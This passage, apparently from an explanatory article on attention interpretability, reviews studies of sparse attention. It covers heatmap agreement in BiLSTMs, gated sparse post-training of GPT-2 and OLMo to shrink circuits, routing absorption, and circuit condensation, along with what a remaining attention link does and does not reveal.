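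Sparse weights usually agreed better with the importance of the hidden states. The arithmetic of the BiLSTM partly explains this, because a state with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the classifier and generally has a gradient of zero as well. Agreement with word importance fell in four of the six cases and rose clearly in only one. When importance was measured by leave-one-out deletion instead of gradients, agreement rose in three cases and fell in three. These results give little reason to expect sparsity to improve a heatmap, though they don't show that it always makes one worse.

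The cause is again context mixing. Meister and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each hidden state was spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. So even if a heatmap shows only three non-zero weights, the hidden states they apply to can depend on most of the words in the text.

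Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention makes networks mix their hidden states even more. Their measurements don't support this well, because the spread was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six cases. They also write that influence on the output spreads over more words as λ rises, but the correlations they report are negative, which would mean the opposite. They acknowledge that an earlier study by Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful under a different measure of explanation.

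### A language model with few links

More recent research uses sparsity for another purpose. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, wanted to reduce the number of attention links that a researcher has to study when tracing how a transformer performs a task. They took trained language models and added a gate A(i,j) to every link, so that a head's output becomes

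y_i = Σ_j A(i,j)·α(i,j)·f(x_j)

Each gate is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the head's query and key determine the probability that it is open. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. It pushes harder to close gates when the loss is below the target and less hard when the loss is above it.

These gates act on single links, whereas gated attention scales a head's whole output. A head can close all its gates and write nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. In the sparse version of GPT-2, attention to the start of the text fell to about zero in layer 5 and all later layers.

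GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44 per cent. A left-to-right head has 2,080 possible links in a text of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, so GPT-2's heads kept fewer than five each on average. Loss rose only slightly. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, and both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. These targets correspond to perplexities about 2 and 4 per cent higher. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

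To compare circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads or links by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They then kept the top-ranked ones and replaced the others until 90 per cent of the preference remained. In one test, which required continuing a repeated string of letters, the resulting circuit had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Across their main tasks, which included the sentences about Mary and John, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

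Part of the reduction in links follows from sparse GPT-2 having about 450 times fewer open links to begin with. The reduction in heads is smaller but more informative, because the training penalised links and not heads.

These findings don't contradict those of Meister and colleagues. The earlier tests are more relevant to a user who wants a heatmap to rank the words of a review, and they give little support for sparse weights and some for diverse hidden states, though only in LSTMs. Draye and colleagues measured the size of circuits, which is relevant to a researcher who wants to trace a computation. Fewer links can make that easier even if no single heatmap ranks the words correctly.

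### Is it still the same model?

A smaller circuit in a retrained model doesn't necessarily describe the original. On two tasks, 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads were the same in GPT-2 before and after sparse training. For links, the overlap was only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this reorganisation as the purpose of the method. But the sparse model's patterns are weak evidence about the original, so anyone who wants to use them to explain a deployed model has to deploy the sparse one.

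The links that survive training are also not necessarily the important ones. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a small, 31-million-parameter transformer together with separate gates on its attention. Perplexity was nearly the same with learned gates (48.73) as with fixed random gates (49.83), because the rest of the model had adapted to whatever gates it was given. When Aquino-Michaels froze an ordinary trained model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones. When the model and gates are trained together, then, knowing which gates are open would reveal little about which links the task requires.

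Draye and colleagues also train the gates and the model together. But their gates use the head's own queries and keys, and their models' loss stays close to the original, so the same failure need not occur. A comparison with equally few random links would test this directly.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) goes further in fitting the model to the explanation. It retrains a model so that one chosen behaviour depends on fewer connections between components (whole attention heads or feed-forward networks). Each round removes the connections that seem least important, then trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs using the remaining connections. The changes are kept only if accuracy and general language performance stay within set limits.

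Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best method without retraining in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. For the task with two names, the circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them with roles described in earlier research. A circuit of comparable accuracy from the unmodified model had 61 heads, 25 of them with described roles. Of 19 circuits small enough to test every possible subset, 11 contained no unnecessary connections.

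Senthil Kumar found that these circuits usually predicted the original model's errors better than equally small circuits found without retraining, which is some evidence that they still describe that model. But the method counts a head as one component no matter how many tokens it attends to, so a small circuit can still contain heads with diffuse attention.

### What one remaining link leaves open

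*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, lists interpretable attention patterns as the benefit of sparse attention training. A pattern with five links is easier to read than one with 2,080, but it shows only where a head attends, not whether the head raises or lowers the logit of the word it attends to.

A closed link also does not remove all of a source's influence. The model computes the softmax over every source before it applies the gates, so a source with a closed gate can still reduce the weights on the others.

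Sparse training also doesn't limit what information a position can accumulate, although having fewer links makes it easier to trace where that information came from. Draye and colleagues show this with the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". In the sparse model, five heads account for 80 per cent of the effect that the features for "large" have on this answer, and all five attend from the last position to "large". In the original model, it takes more than forty heads to account for the same share.

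To explain the attention to that position, the researchers still had to break the vectors into features. They found that features for both "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys there, so "opposite" helped determine the attention even though a heatmap of the five links would highlight only "large".
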